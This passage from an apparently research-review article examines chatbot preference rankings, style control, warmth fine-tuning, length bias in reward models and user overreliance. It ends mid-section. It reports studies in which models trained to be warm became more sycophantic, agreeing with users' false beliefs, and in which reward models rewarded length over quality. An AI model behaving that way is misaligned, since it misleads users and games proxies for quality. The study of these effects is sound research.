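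Dubois and colleagues also found that length control raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is good evidence that the LLM judge had favoured long answers more than people do. But Arena's ranking is based on votes by people, who also favour long answers, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the corrected ranking was more accurate. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that internet users may pay more attention to surface features than to factuality.

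*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applies Arena's version of the correction to Arena-Hard, another test with an LLM judge. It describes the aim as finding what the preference would be if every model had the same style. That aim is reasonable, but it concerns preference rather than factual accuracy.

### Equal style does not mean equal accuracy

Removing style effects from votes does not leave a measure of accuracy, because voters can be wrong about the facts. The two plain honey answers are equally long and have no formatting, so the style term between them is practically zero and style control leaves the votes as they are. If most voters believed that honey was safe for a six-month-old baby, the wrong answer would win with or without style control.

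Style control removes only the effects of the style features that were measured. The adjusted scores still reflect relevance, completeness, agreement with the voter's opinions and any unmeasured style, as well as accuracy to the extent that voters noticed it. The experiments with planted errors suggest that ordinary voters miss many mistakes, and adjusting for length can't correct for the ones they missed.

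In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same unfinished model, and visitors compared the results with NVIDIA's own finished version. NVIDIA's version had the highest rating before style control, which brought it level with the best of the ten and left it well ahead of the rest. Yet all ten scored higher than NVIDIA's version on AA-Omniscience, the factual test that penalizes wrong answers. They may have done so by declining more questions rather than answering more correctly, but the style-controlled ratings would still have been a poor way to rank the models' accuracy.

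The correction also leaves some style effects in the votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. They measured 13 features, including readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety. With everything else held constant, one standard deviation more vocabulary variety went with 16.8% higher odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing), compared with 11.0% for bold text and 8.3% for length. For two equal models, 16.8% higher odds means winning 54% of the time instead of 50%.

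Arena's original four features do not include vocabulary, so a model would keep the advantage of a rich vocabulary. It is less clear whether it should, because Zilinskas and colleagues note that precise technical terms also make vocabulary more varied, and such terms can be part of a good answer.

### When length carries real content

The opposite error is to remove too much. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps will be longer and may also be better as a result. The quality of the reasoning is then a confounder because it affects both length and votes. Since the formula includes only length, it attributes to length some of the votes that good reasoning won, then subtracts them from the models that reason most fully.

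Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the length, which in turn affects the verdict. Removing a mediator makes sense if the goal is to exclude its influence on the verdict. But removing the effect of length can also remove some of the effect of useful content, since a model can hardly include an extra warning without using more words.

The French votes suggest that longer answers often do contain more content. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning when the answers were short, but only 6.3% when they were already long. This roughly fits voters who wanted a complete answer and lost interest in extra length once they had one. If voters simply liked long text, the effect should shrink more slowly, though it might still shrink.

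In *RSI Arena*, the chatbot trained by the agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote very short answers, with a median of 61 tokens, and finished last. Style control raised its rating by 91 points but left it last, 207 points behind NVIDIA's version. The agent then received the records of its model's comparisons, including the votes, and had three days to improve the model. The new version wrote a median of 508 tokens and trailed by only 35 points after style control.

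If the correction had removed exactly the effect of length, writing more could not by itself have closed that gap. Either the longer answers contained more useful information, or the correction was too small for such extremely short answers. The model may also have improved in other ways, and the two rounds had different voters and questions. Huang, Wang and colleagues found that length did not fully explain such gains, because another agent's model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

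Style control uses one coefficient per feature for every kind of question, so it corrects too much in some conversations and too little in others. On Compar:IA, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when the user had sent a single message, but only 7.4% higher odds in longer conversations. Across topics, the increase in odds ranged from 15.0% for education to 63.7% for politics, though some of these estimates are rough.

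The coefficients also differ between sites and over time. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) mattered more than length (0.17), the reverse of LMSYS's result. In the second round, the coefficient for length rose to 0.39 and bold text had no effect. These estimates are imprecise, since the first round had only about 800 votes and the second 1,100, but they are a good reason not to apply one site's coefficients to another.

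### Do corrected rankings match other tests better?

LMSYS began its post by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, when people's experience suggested otherwise. Style control lowered GPT-4o-mini and raised Claude, as expected. The changes were larger on Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, where turning on style control lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and dropped Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the corrected order more believable, but Zilinskas and colleagues warn that this belief comes from what people already thought of these models, so it is weak evidence that the correction works.

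They therefore compared the French rankings with tests that don't depend on votes. If style control brings out ability, the corrected ranking should agree with such tests more closely. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order:

| Test | Models compared | Raw votes | Formatting controlled | All 13 features controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad ability) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
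| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the agreement on all seven tests that Zilinskas and colleagues used, including these four. Controlling for everything lowered it on all but the programming test. The differences for formatting were too small to rule out chance, and some of the models that moved most, such as GPT-5.3, were missing from the broad index. The researchers conclude that the correction changes what the ranking tracks but has not been shown to make it track ability any better. They recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side.

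*RSI Arena* provides similar evidence. Across its ten chatbots, progress on 12 benchmarks correlated at 0.73 with raw ratings and 0.72 with style-controlled ratings. There is no sign that style control improved the correlation, though ten models are too few to detect a modest improvement.

A likely reason is that good models also format their answers more. On Compar:IA, the correlation between how much formatting a model used and its raw rating was 0.60. Correcting for formatting would then remove some of the effect of ability from the ratings, along with the bias. These benchmarks are also an imperfect measure, because most cover science, mathematics and programming, and none covers the everyday factual claims in the answers people voted on.

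### What a randomised trial would add

Every analysis of votes described here is observational, because researchers looked for patterns in existing votes rather than varying the style of the responses themselves. LMSYS acknowledged this in 2024 and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Arena gave the same warning in its study of tone, noting that positive answers might simply be better. Zilinskas and colleagues say that settling the question requires an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed.

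Formatting would be the easiest feature to test. A site could randomly display an answer either with headings and bold text or as plain paragraphs. Because the words would be the same, any difference in win rate would be an effect of formatting. Suppose the formatted version won 51% of the time, while the observational estimate was 54%. Most of the apparent effect would then come from what formatted answers tend to contain, and a site that subtracted the full amount would penalize good models. Loading time would be almost as easy to test, because the site could randomly delay some finished answers by a few seconds and see whether people liked them more.

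Length is harder to change on its own, because cutting or padding an answer often changes its claims too. Somebody would have to check that both versions in each pair make the same claims.

Even a perfect experiment on style would not measure accuracy. One remedy is to ask voters about accuracy directly. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, which collects separate votes on different qualities. The project paid 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States, balanced by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, to compare 28 models. With this sample, it is easier to tell whose preferences a ranking represents than with a website's self-selected visitors. But a separate vote on any quality is still an opinion, and the crowd workers who judged planted errors did no better when asked about accuracy alone.

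The more promising remedy is to measure accuracy independently of the voters. Researchers could check the claims in a sample of answers and add the difference in accuracy between two answers to the formula, alongside length and formatting. Its coefficient would show how much voters reward a true answer over a false one in the same style. If the coefficient were close to zero for medical questions, for example, people could not use any ranking based on votes, corrected or not, to decide which chatbot to trust on those questions.

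## What happens to accuracy when a model's style is retrained

Developers can change a chatbot's style by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. If style and accuracy were separate inside the model, developers could make it friendlier without affecting its accuracy. Researchers have tested this by retraining models and checking their answers against known facts.

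Style turned out to be easier to train than accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned smaller, open models on answers written by ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models remained far behind ChatGPT on factual tests, except on tasks that resembled their training examples. Fine-tuning had given them ChatGPT's style without its knowledge. Later work suggests that training for style can also reduce accuracy.

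### Making five models warmer

The main evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, which *Nature* published in April. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats that ChatGPT users had donated. These contained 3,667 responses, covering factual, creative and technical requests, advice and refusals.
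2. They had GPT-4o rewrite each response as if the user's closest and most supportive friend had written it. The instructions were to preserve every fact, add little length and use no emojis.
3. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o.
4. They gave each original model and its warm version the same questions, which had checkable answers. There were 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation.
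5. They asked the questions again with a remark added about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the chatbot or what was at stake. They also asked every version with and without a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. On a sample of 235 answers, it agreed with one of the researchers on 90% and with another on 86%. The retrained models sounded warmer to human raters and also rated higher on the automatic warmth score described earlier.

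The warm models had higher error rates than the originals on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for the model and the test, the average increase was 7.43 points. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points.

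Some wrong answers show how friendliness and error can go together. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small proposed to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and wrote that many believe he escaped. The warm GPT-4o, asked to name the deadliest war in which the United States took no part, chose the Second World War and then mentioned the significant role the United States had played in it.

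### Where "10 to 30 percentage points" comes from

The paper's abstract says that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, which is hard to square with an average of 7.43. The preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives separate figures for each model. The table shows the rise in errors, in percentage points:

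| Model | Question alone | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

On plain questions, only Mistral-Small's errors rose by more than 10 points. Errors rose by at least 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and message, and most of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The "10 to 30" range therefore describes the larger effects rather than the typical one. The table also shows that sadness widened the gap for the warm versions of Qwen-32B and both Llama models, but narrowed it for those of GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

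Some press coverage reported the percentage-point increases as per cent. A caption in Neuroscience News' *“Warm” AI Chatbots Are More Likely to Lie* says that warm chatbots are "between 10 to 30 percent more likely" to make factual errors. If a model gets 20% of questions wrong, an error rate 10 percentage points higher is 30%, but an error rate 10% higher is 22%. In relative terms, errors in the *Nature* study rose by an average of 60% across the four tests. The word "lie" in the headline is also misleading, since the researchers measured errors, not intentions.

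The Oxford Internet Institute's project page for the study (2026) gives another widely quoted figure, that warm models are about 40% more likely to reinforce users' false beliefs. This one does seem to be a relative increase, because averaging the preprint's figures for messages with a false belief gives error rates of about 24% for the original models and 35% for the warm ones.

Not all of those extra errors show sycophancy, because a model may give the wrong answer whatever the user believes. In the preprint, the warm models' error rate was 7.6 points higher than the originals' when users stated no belief and 11.0 points higher when they stated a false one. Only the 3.4-point difference is extra agreement with false beliefs that warmth training caused.

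### Four checks on the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked four other explanations.

In tests of general ability, most warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The clear exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. So the larger models, at least, hadn't simply become less capable.

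Answer length explains little of the effect either. The warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and the error rate was 0.32 points higher for every 100 fewer characters. But adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth training only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most informative check was to retrain three of the models on the same conversations in a direct, concise and unemotional "cold" style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were below the warm models' in every condition. According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold texts by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the warm rewriting had introduced factual mistakes, the cold texts should have contained many of them too, yet the cold models stayed accurate.

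Finally, the researchers instructed the original models to be warm, without retraining them. This had weaker and less consistent effects than retraining. In the preprint's figures, Qwen-32B lost 4 points of accuracy on plain questions and up to 12 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B gained 4 points on plain questions and lost at most 4 when the user stated a false belief. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for 13 small open models told to play agreeable or disagreeable characters. Some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, were markedly more sycophantic when playing agreeable characters, but others showed no such effect or the reverse.

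### How far the checks go

The rewriting is the weakest part of the *Nature* study. The researchers compared only 50 of the 3,667 warm responses with their originals. Even if all 50 were faultless, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size) means that up to 6% of the rest, or about 220 responses, could have contained mistakes. The cold models make such mistakes a less likely explanation for the warm models' lower accuracy, but they don't rule it out.

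Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold texts also differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. They told GPT-4o to make the cold versions concise and focused on information, which might itself improve accuracy. For the warm versions, they told it to validate users' feelings and offer reassurance. Validating a feeling is different from endorsing a false claim, but a model trained on examples of validation could easily learn to endorse false claims too. The experiment therefore tested a friendly manner together with some of the habits that usually accompany it.

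A smaller concern is that the researchers left out answers in which a model declined to respond, except on the disinformation test. The original Llama-70B declined 633 medical prompts and the warm version only 50, so the warm version may have attempted harder questions. But this can't explain the overall result, because GPT-4o declined about as often before and after retraining, and the warm Mistral-Small declined more often than the original.

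Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o date from 2024, so current models may not lose as much accuracy. GPT-4o's error rate on plain questions rose by about half, from 8.2% to 12.2%. It was the most accurate of the five models and still lost relatively few points, which might suggest that better models are more robust. Commercial developers may also use more elaborate training that protects accuracy better.

### Retraining without changing the tone

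A cold style is still a change of style. A more direct control is to retrain a model on the same conversations with their tone unchanged, and Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, did so in October. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original responses or warm rewrites. Averaged over the three models, the results on three of the tests that both studies used were:

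| Test | Accuracy before retraining | Change, original tone | Change, warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | −7 points | −6 points |
| TriviaQA | 56% | −7 points | −7 points |
| MedQA | 64% | −5 points | −5 points |

Warm rewriting made almost no difference to these averages. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between the long, varied training conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

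This seriously challenges the earlier result but doesn't overturn it, because the experiments differed in important ways. Ibrahim and colleagues gave cold training only to the larger models, which kept their accuracy. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, on about ten times as many conversations. Llama-8B's fall on MMLU suggests that small models may forget more when retrained on anything, and that loss could hide an effect of warmth. Both teams could be right about the models they tested.

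The test formats differed too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, in which a model can't comfort users or talk around correcting them. On TriviaQA they required an exact match with the reference answer, so a model could lose marks for its wording. Their sycophancy test covered opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, where agreeing with the user isn't necessarily a factual error.

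Some of their own results also suggest that warmth can lower accuracy even without retraining, though how much depends on the model and the task. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B the warm instructions from the earlier study, its accuracy fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. GPT-4o-mini lost only 1 and 2 points on the same tests. But the instructions raised Llama's score on mathematics problems from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a long, detailed prompt helped it organise its reasoning.

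To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to train large models on warm, cold and unchanged versions of the same conversations, then mark each model's free-text answers.

### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

Shi and colleagues also tried to build models that were warm without losing accuracy. They assembled 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests more closely and had GPT-4o answer them in one of two ways. One set of answers was warm throughout. In the other, the tone varied: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm when correcting users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

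Accuracy now held up much better, with the uniformly warm models staying within 3 points of the originals on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. When the researchers added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions, two of these models lost about as much accuracy on the factual tests as their originals did, so sadness did not have the special effect seen earlier.

These models may have kept their accuracy partly because their style had changed so little. On a five-point scale for empathy in counselling answers, two of the warm models gained 0.14 and 0.09 points and the third lost 0.39. Warm training on ShareGPT had raised the first two models' scores by 0.81 and 0.94. Other automatic evaluators usually rated the warm models as more empathetic than the originals, so their style did change somewhat. Some of the training examples also came from the same collections as the test questions,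 which could have offset losses in accuracy.

The uniformly warm models still scored 9 to 23 points lower than the originals on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pushes it to. The models with a varied tone scored higher than the uniformly warm ones in all three cases, though two of them still scored below the originals. Similarly, in the *Nature* study, friendliness did the most harm when a true answer meant disagreeing with someone.

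Accuracy also fell when Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward based mainly on empathy. The model's counselling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its TriviaQA accuracy fell from 35% to 29%. This was a single training run on one small model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. Neither team has yet produced a model that is much warmer and just as accurate under pressure.

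### Why warmth and agreement might come together

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the link. People often soften hard truths to keep the peace, so a model may learn from the human conversations in its training data that kind speakers avoid contradicting others. Human raters may also have rewarded agreeable answers during later training.

Older evidence supports the second explanation. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the human preference data used to train such models. According to the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), the study found that answers matching the user's stated view often earned higher ratings, and that training a model to maximise those ratings could make it less truthful. This can happen even if raters don't value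 flattery, because someone who mistakenly thinks honey is safe for babies will give the correct answer a lower rating.

If preference data already links agreement with approval, training a model to be friendlier could strengthen its tendency to agree. Nobody has yet traced the warm models' errors to such data, so this explanation is plausible but undemonstrated.

### Teaching a reward model to separate length from quality

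Another approach is to prevent the reward model, which scores answers during training, from treating style as quality. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attempt this for length in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*.

The researchers first showed that ordinary reward models make little use of the question. They trained six models on pairs of answers that people had compared, then tested whether each model scored the preferred answer higher in new pairs. The 2025 version of the paper reports that the models did so 56% to 64% of the time, and 58% to 65% of the time when every question was replaced with the words "empty prompt". The preferred answer was the longer one in about 60% of the pairs, so a model could do as well by always choosing the longer answer. Although the models favoured longer answers, they did no better than chance when a prompt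 set a word limit and only one of two suitable answers obeyed it.

An ordinary reward model learns from two answers to one prompt. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as Arena, with a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x in place of a chatbot's strength:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, y_A) − r(x, y_B))

Cai and colleagues add comparisons in which the answer stays the same and the prompt changes. Suppose a rater preferred the plain, correct honey answer to the plain, wrong one. Both have 13 words, and the new comparisons might be:

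| Answer | Should score higher under | Should score lower under |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred (correct) | "May my baby have honey?" | "May my baby have honey? Use at least 50 words." |
| Rejected (wrong) | "May my baby have honey? Use at most 20 words." | "May my baby have honey?" |

In the first row, the added instruction sets a limit that the answer breaks, so the score should fall. In the second, the answer meets the limit, so the score should rise. Let y₊ be the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one, with x₁ the prompt whose limit y₊ breaks and x₂ the prompt whose limit y₋ meets. Training then minimises the average of:

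−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x₁, y₊)) − λ log σ(r(x₂, y₋) − r(x, y₋))

Each term shrinks as the model scores the right prompt further above the wrong one, and λ sets the weight of the second row relative to the first. The same answer appears on both sides of each comparison, so its length alone can't decide which side wins, and the model has to compare the length with what the prompt requested. The model learns that the wrong honey answer suits one prompt better than the other, not that the answer is good. It still learns which answers people prefer from the ordinary comparisons, which stay in the training data.

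Cai and colleagues report in their conference summary that their reward models outperformed earlier methods of reducing length bias. Chatbots trained with their technique won more comparisons on quality and wrote shorter answers than chatbots trained with the earlier methods.

"Quality" here still means what people preferred. To test the reward models fairly, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the answers so that the preferred one was longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. This removes the advantage of length but, like style control, doesn't correct the raters' factual mistakes.

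A reward model should not always ignore length, because users sometimes ask for detail, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out. Fein and colleagues, who tested reward models on padded mathematics answers, set the more precise goal that length should not affect the score when correctness is the same. Meeting this goal requires training or test pairs whose facts someone has checked.

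Cai and colleagues think their method could in principle extend to other kinds of instruction. For warmth, the reward model might score the same friendly answer twice, once with a request for comfort and once with a request for bare facts. This could teach it when users want warmth, but it would need other examples to learn that a comforting answer about honey has to be true.

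## How style changes whether users believe wrong answers

Retraining a model to sound warmer can make its answers less accurate. Even when accuracy stays the same, style can mislead users by changing which answers they believe. Measuring this effect requires both the share of right answers that users accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. The second is the rate of overreliance. A single figure for how often users agree with a chatbot mixes the two, so it could rise because users accept more right answers or because they accept more wrong ones.

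### One hundred answers in two styles

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, in either a plain or a persuasive style. The acceptance rates here are invented:

| | Plain style | Persuasive style |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 85% of 80 = 68 | 90% of 80 = 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% of 20 = 8 | 70% of 20 = 14 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all those accepted | 8/76 = 11% | 14/86 = 16% |

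The model is 80% accurate in both columns, so an accuracy test would score the two styles the same. But the persuasive style gives users four more true beliefs and six more false ones. That might be tolerable for trivia questions, but not for advice about medicines.

The balance between true and false beliefs also depends on how accurate the model is. If a share p of its answers is right, the persuasive style adds 5p true beliefs and 30(1 − p) false ones per 100 answers. These are equal when p is 6/7, or about 86%. With a 95% accurate model, the style would add nearly five true beliefs and only 1.5 false ones, although users would be just as likely to believe each wrong answer they saw.

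A style can therefore make users more likely to believe any answer, or it can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The persuasive style here makes users more likely to believe both kinds of answer but worse at telling them apart, since the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers narrows from 45 points to 20.

### A warm chatbot and a neutral one

The quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues, described earlier, measured both rates for two chatbots built on GPT-4.1, one warm and one neutral. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from one chatbot, which got three of them wrong. The chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and participants could also message it, press a button to search Google, or consult any other source.

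The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. One question was which non-primates were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous. The chatbot's wrong answer was elephants.

The warm chatbot gave reworded versions of the neutral chatbot's answers so that the facts would stay the same. Each warm answer began "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral one came across as fairly warm.

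Yazan and colleagues report the effects of warmth as changes in log-odds, which convert to these multiples of the odds:

| Outcome | Odds with the warm chatbot, relative to the neutral one | p |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 2.05 | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with a right answer | 1.93 | 0.057 |
| Finding the correct option when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.347 |

The first two effects are almost the same size, though only the first is statistically significant. The researchers stress that warmth increased agreement when the chatbot was wrong, but the simpler reading is that warmth made people more willing to agree in general and the experiment was barely large enough to detect it.

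Even a general effect of this kind raises acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones. In the invented example, applying these odds to the plain style would raise acceptance of right answers from 85% to 92%, and of wrong answers from 40% to 58%. Acceptance of right answers has less room to rise because users already accept most of them.

The third row shows no clear loss of accuracy. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Extra agreement with the chatbot would not lower accuracy in those cases.

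Yazan and colleagues call the influence of warmth "indirect" and suggest that it nudges people subconsciously when sources conflict, but they didn't test this explanation. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they had decided whom to trust, and four of them saw it as a drawback. This is weak evidence either way, because people often don't notice such influences, as with most of the students who watched the warm or cold instructor.

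The analysis adjusted for participants' confidence, the number of pages they visited and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. These were all measured after participants had seen a warm or neutral answer, so warmth could have affected them, and adjusting for them could have distorted the estimated effect of warmth.

Yazan and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed findings. In a 2025 experiment, users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. In a 2024 experiment, people found information more credible when it was presented conversationally rather than as static text, and they had more trouble detecting inaccuracies. But in the team's own earlier study, warmth didn't make people more accepting of chatbots.

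### Who checked the answers

Free access to the web did not solve the problem, partly because some people used it much more than others. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. 87% of participants used at least one source or sent the chatbot at least one message.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit an ordinary website, and people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were somewhat more likely to. Neither warmth nor knowledge of AI terms made a significant difference. Most worryingly, people checked right and wrong answers about equally often, so they weren't spotting the answers that needed checking.

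Trust in chatbots improved results when the chatbot was right and worsened them when it was wrong. Doubting the chatbot's ability did the opposite, so it protected people from errors but also led to underreliance. Yazan and colleagues describe this trust as something participants already had, but they measured it after the six questions. Half the answers were wrong, so participants who checked them might have lost trust by then.

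Visiting more ordinary websites didn't predict accuracy, presumably because websites disagree on the questions asked. Consulting other AI sources did predict higher accuracy, and the researchers recommend it. But in their own breakdown, people who generally consulted more AI sources were more accurate, while the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more of them. The higher accuracy may therefore reflect the kind of people who consult a second AI rather than the information it gives them.

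The participants may not be typical either, because most people abandoned the survey when they learned that they had to install the tracking extension.

### Answers that begin "I'm not sure"

Users can learn from a hedge that an answer might be wrong, but warmth gives them no information about whether it is right. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Four answers were right and four were wrong.

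One group of participants saw AI answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". The hedge was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). A fourth group got no AI answers. All participants could search the web.

Because the questions had only two possible answers, accuracy on each half of the questions gives the acceptance rates directly:

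| Group | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| AI with general hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% |

The figures for the group without AI measure how often people reached the AI's answers on their own. Compared with that baseline, the unhedged AI raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 32.

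In an exploratory analysis, first-person hedges lowered users' acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points without lowering their acceptance of right ones. Users' overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%, which was statistically significant. General hedges produced a smaller gain that was not significant.

The hedges seem to have helped by making people more careful. The researchers placed them at random, so they could not have helped by marking the wrong answers. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They also accepted 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% in the group that saw no hedges, so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful even with unhedged answers.

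Even with first-person hedges, which added a few words to the start of half the answers, people did slightly worse than those with no AI, who averaged 74.2%. But this AI was right only half the time. If people accepted a more accurate AI's answers at the same rates, the unhedged version would start to help once about 75% of its answers were right, and the version with first-person hedges would start to help at about 58%.

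First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, so a company competing for users has a reason to avoid such hedges. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, which puts users at risk of relying on wrong answers.

Newer evidence is less encouraging about hedging. The low-confidence signals that Warren and colleagues tested made people slightly more doubtful of both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart.

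### Longer explanations, no better judgement

A long explanation could help readers by giving them more reasoning to check. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia.

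In the main experiment, 179 of these people saw explanations of three lengths and three levels of certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The briefest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a participant rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between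 the two.

One likely reason is that the model first chose its answer and then explained that choice in response to a second prompt, so wrong answers came with supporting reasons too. The long explanations included extra reasons, so the experiment varied substance as well as style. But readers without specialist knowledge couldn't use those reasons, and seem to have taken length itself as a sign of quality.

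The models' explanations conveyed less about whether an answer was right than the models' own probabilities did. The probability each model assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the responses where the two already matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model had given a low probability. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this from existing responses and did not test a chatbot that hedges appropriately.

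Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge when to doubt the model, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing when to doubt an answer only helps people who can find a better one. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which may be why hedging improved their answers.

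### Medical answers that doctors doubted

Users can find a doubtful answer convincing even when nobody has made it warmer, longer or more confident. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI's answers. The researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low, then selected 30 of each, along with 30 answers written by doctors.

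In one experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them:

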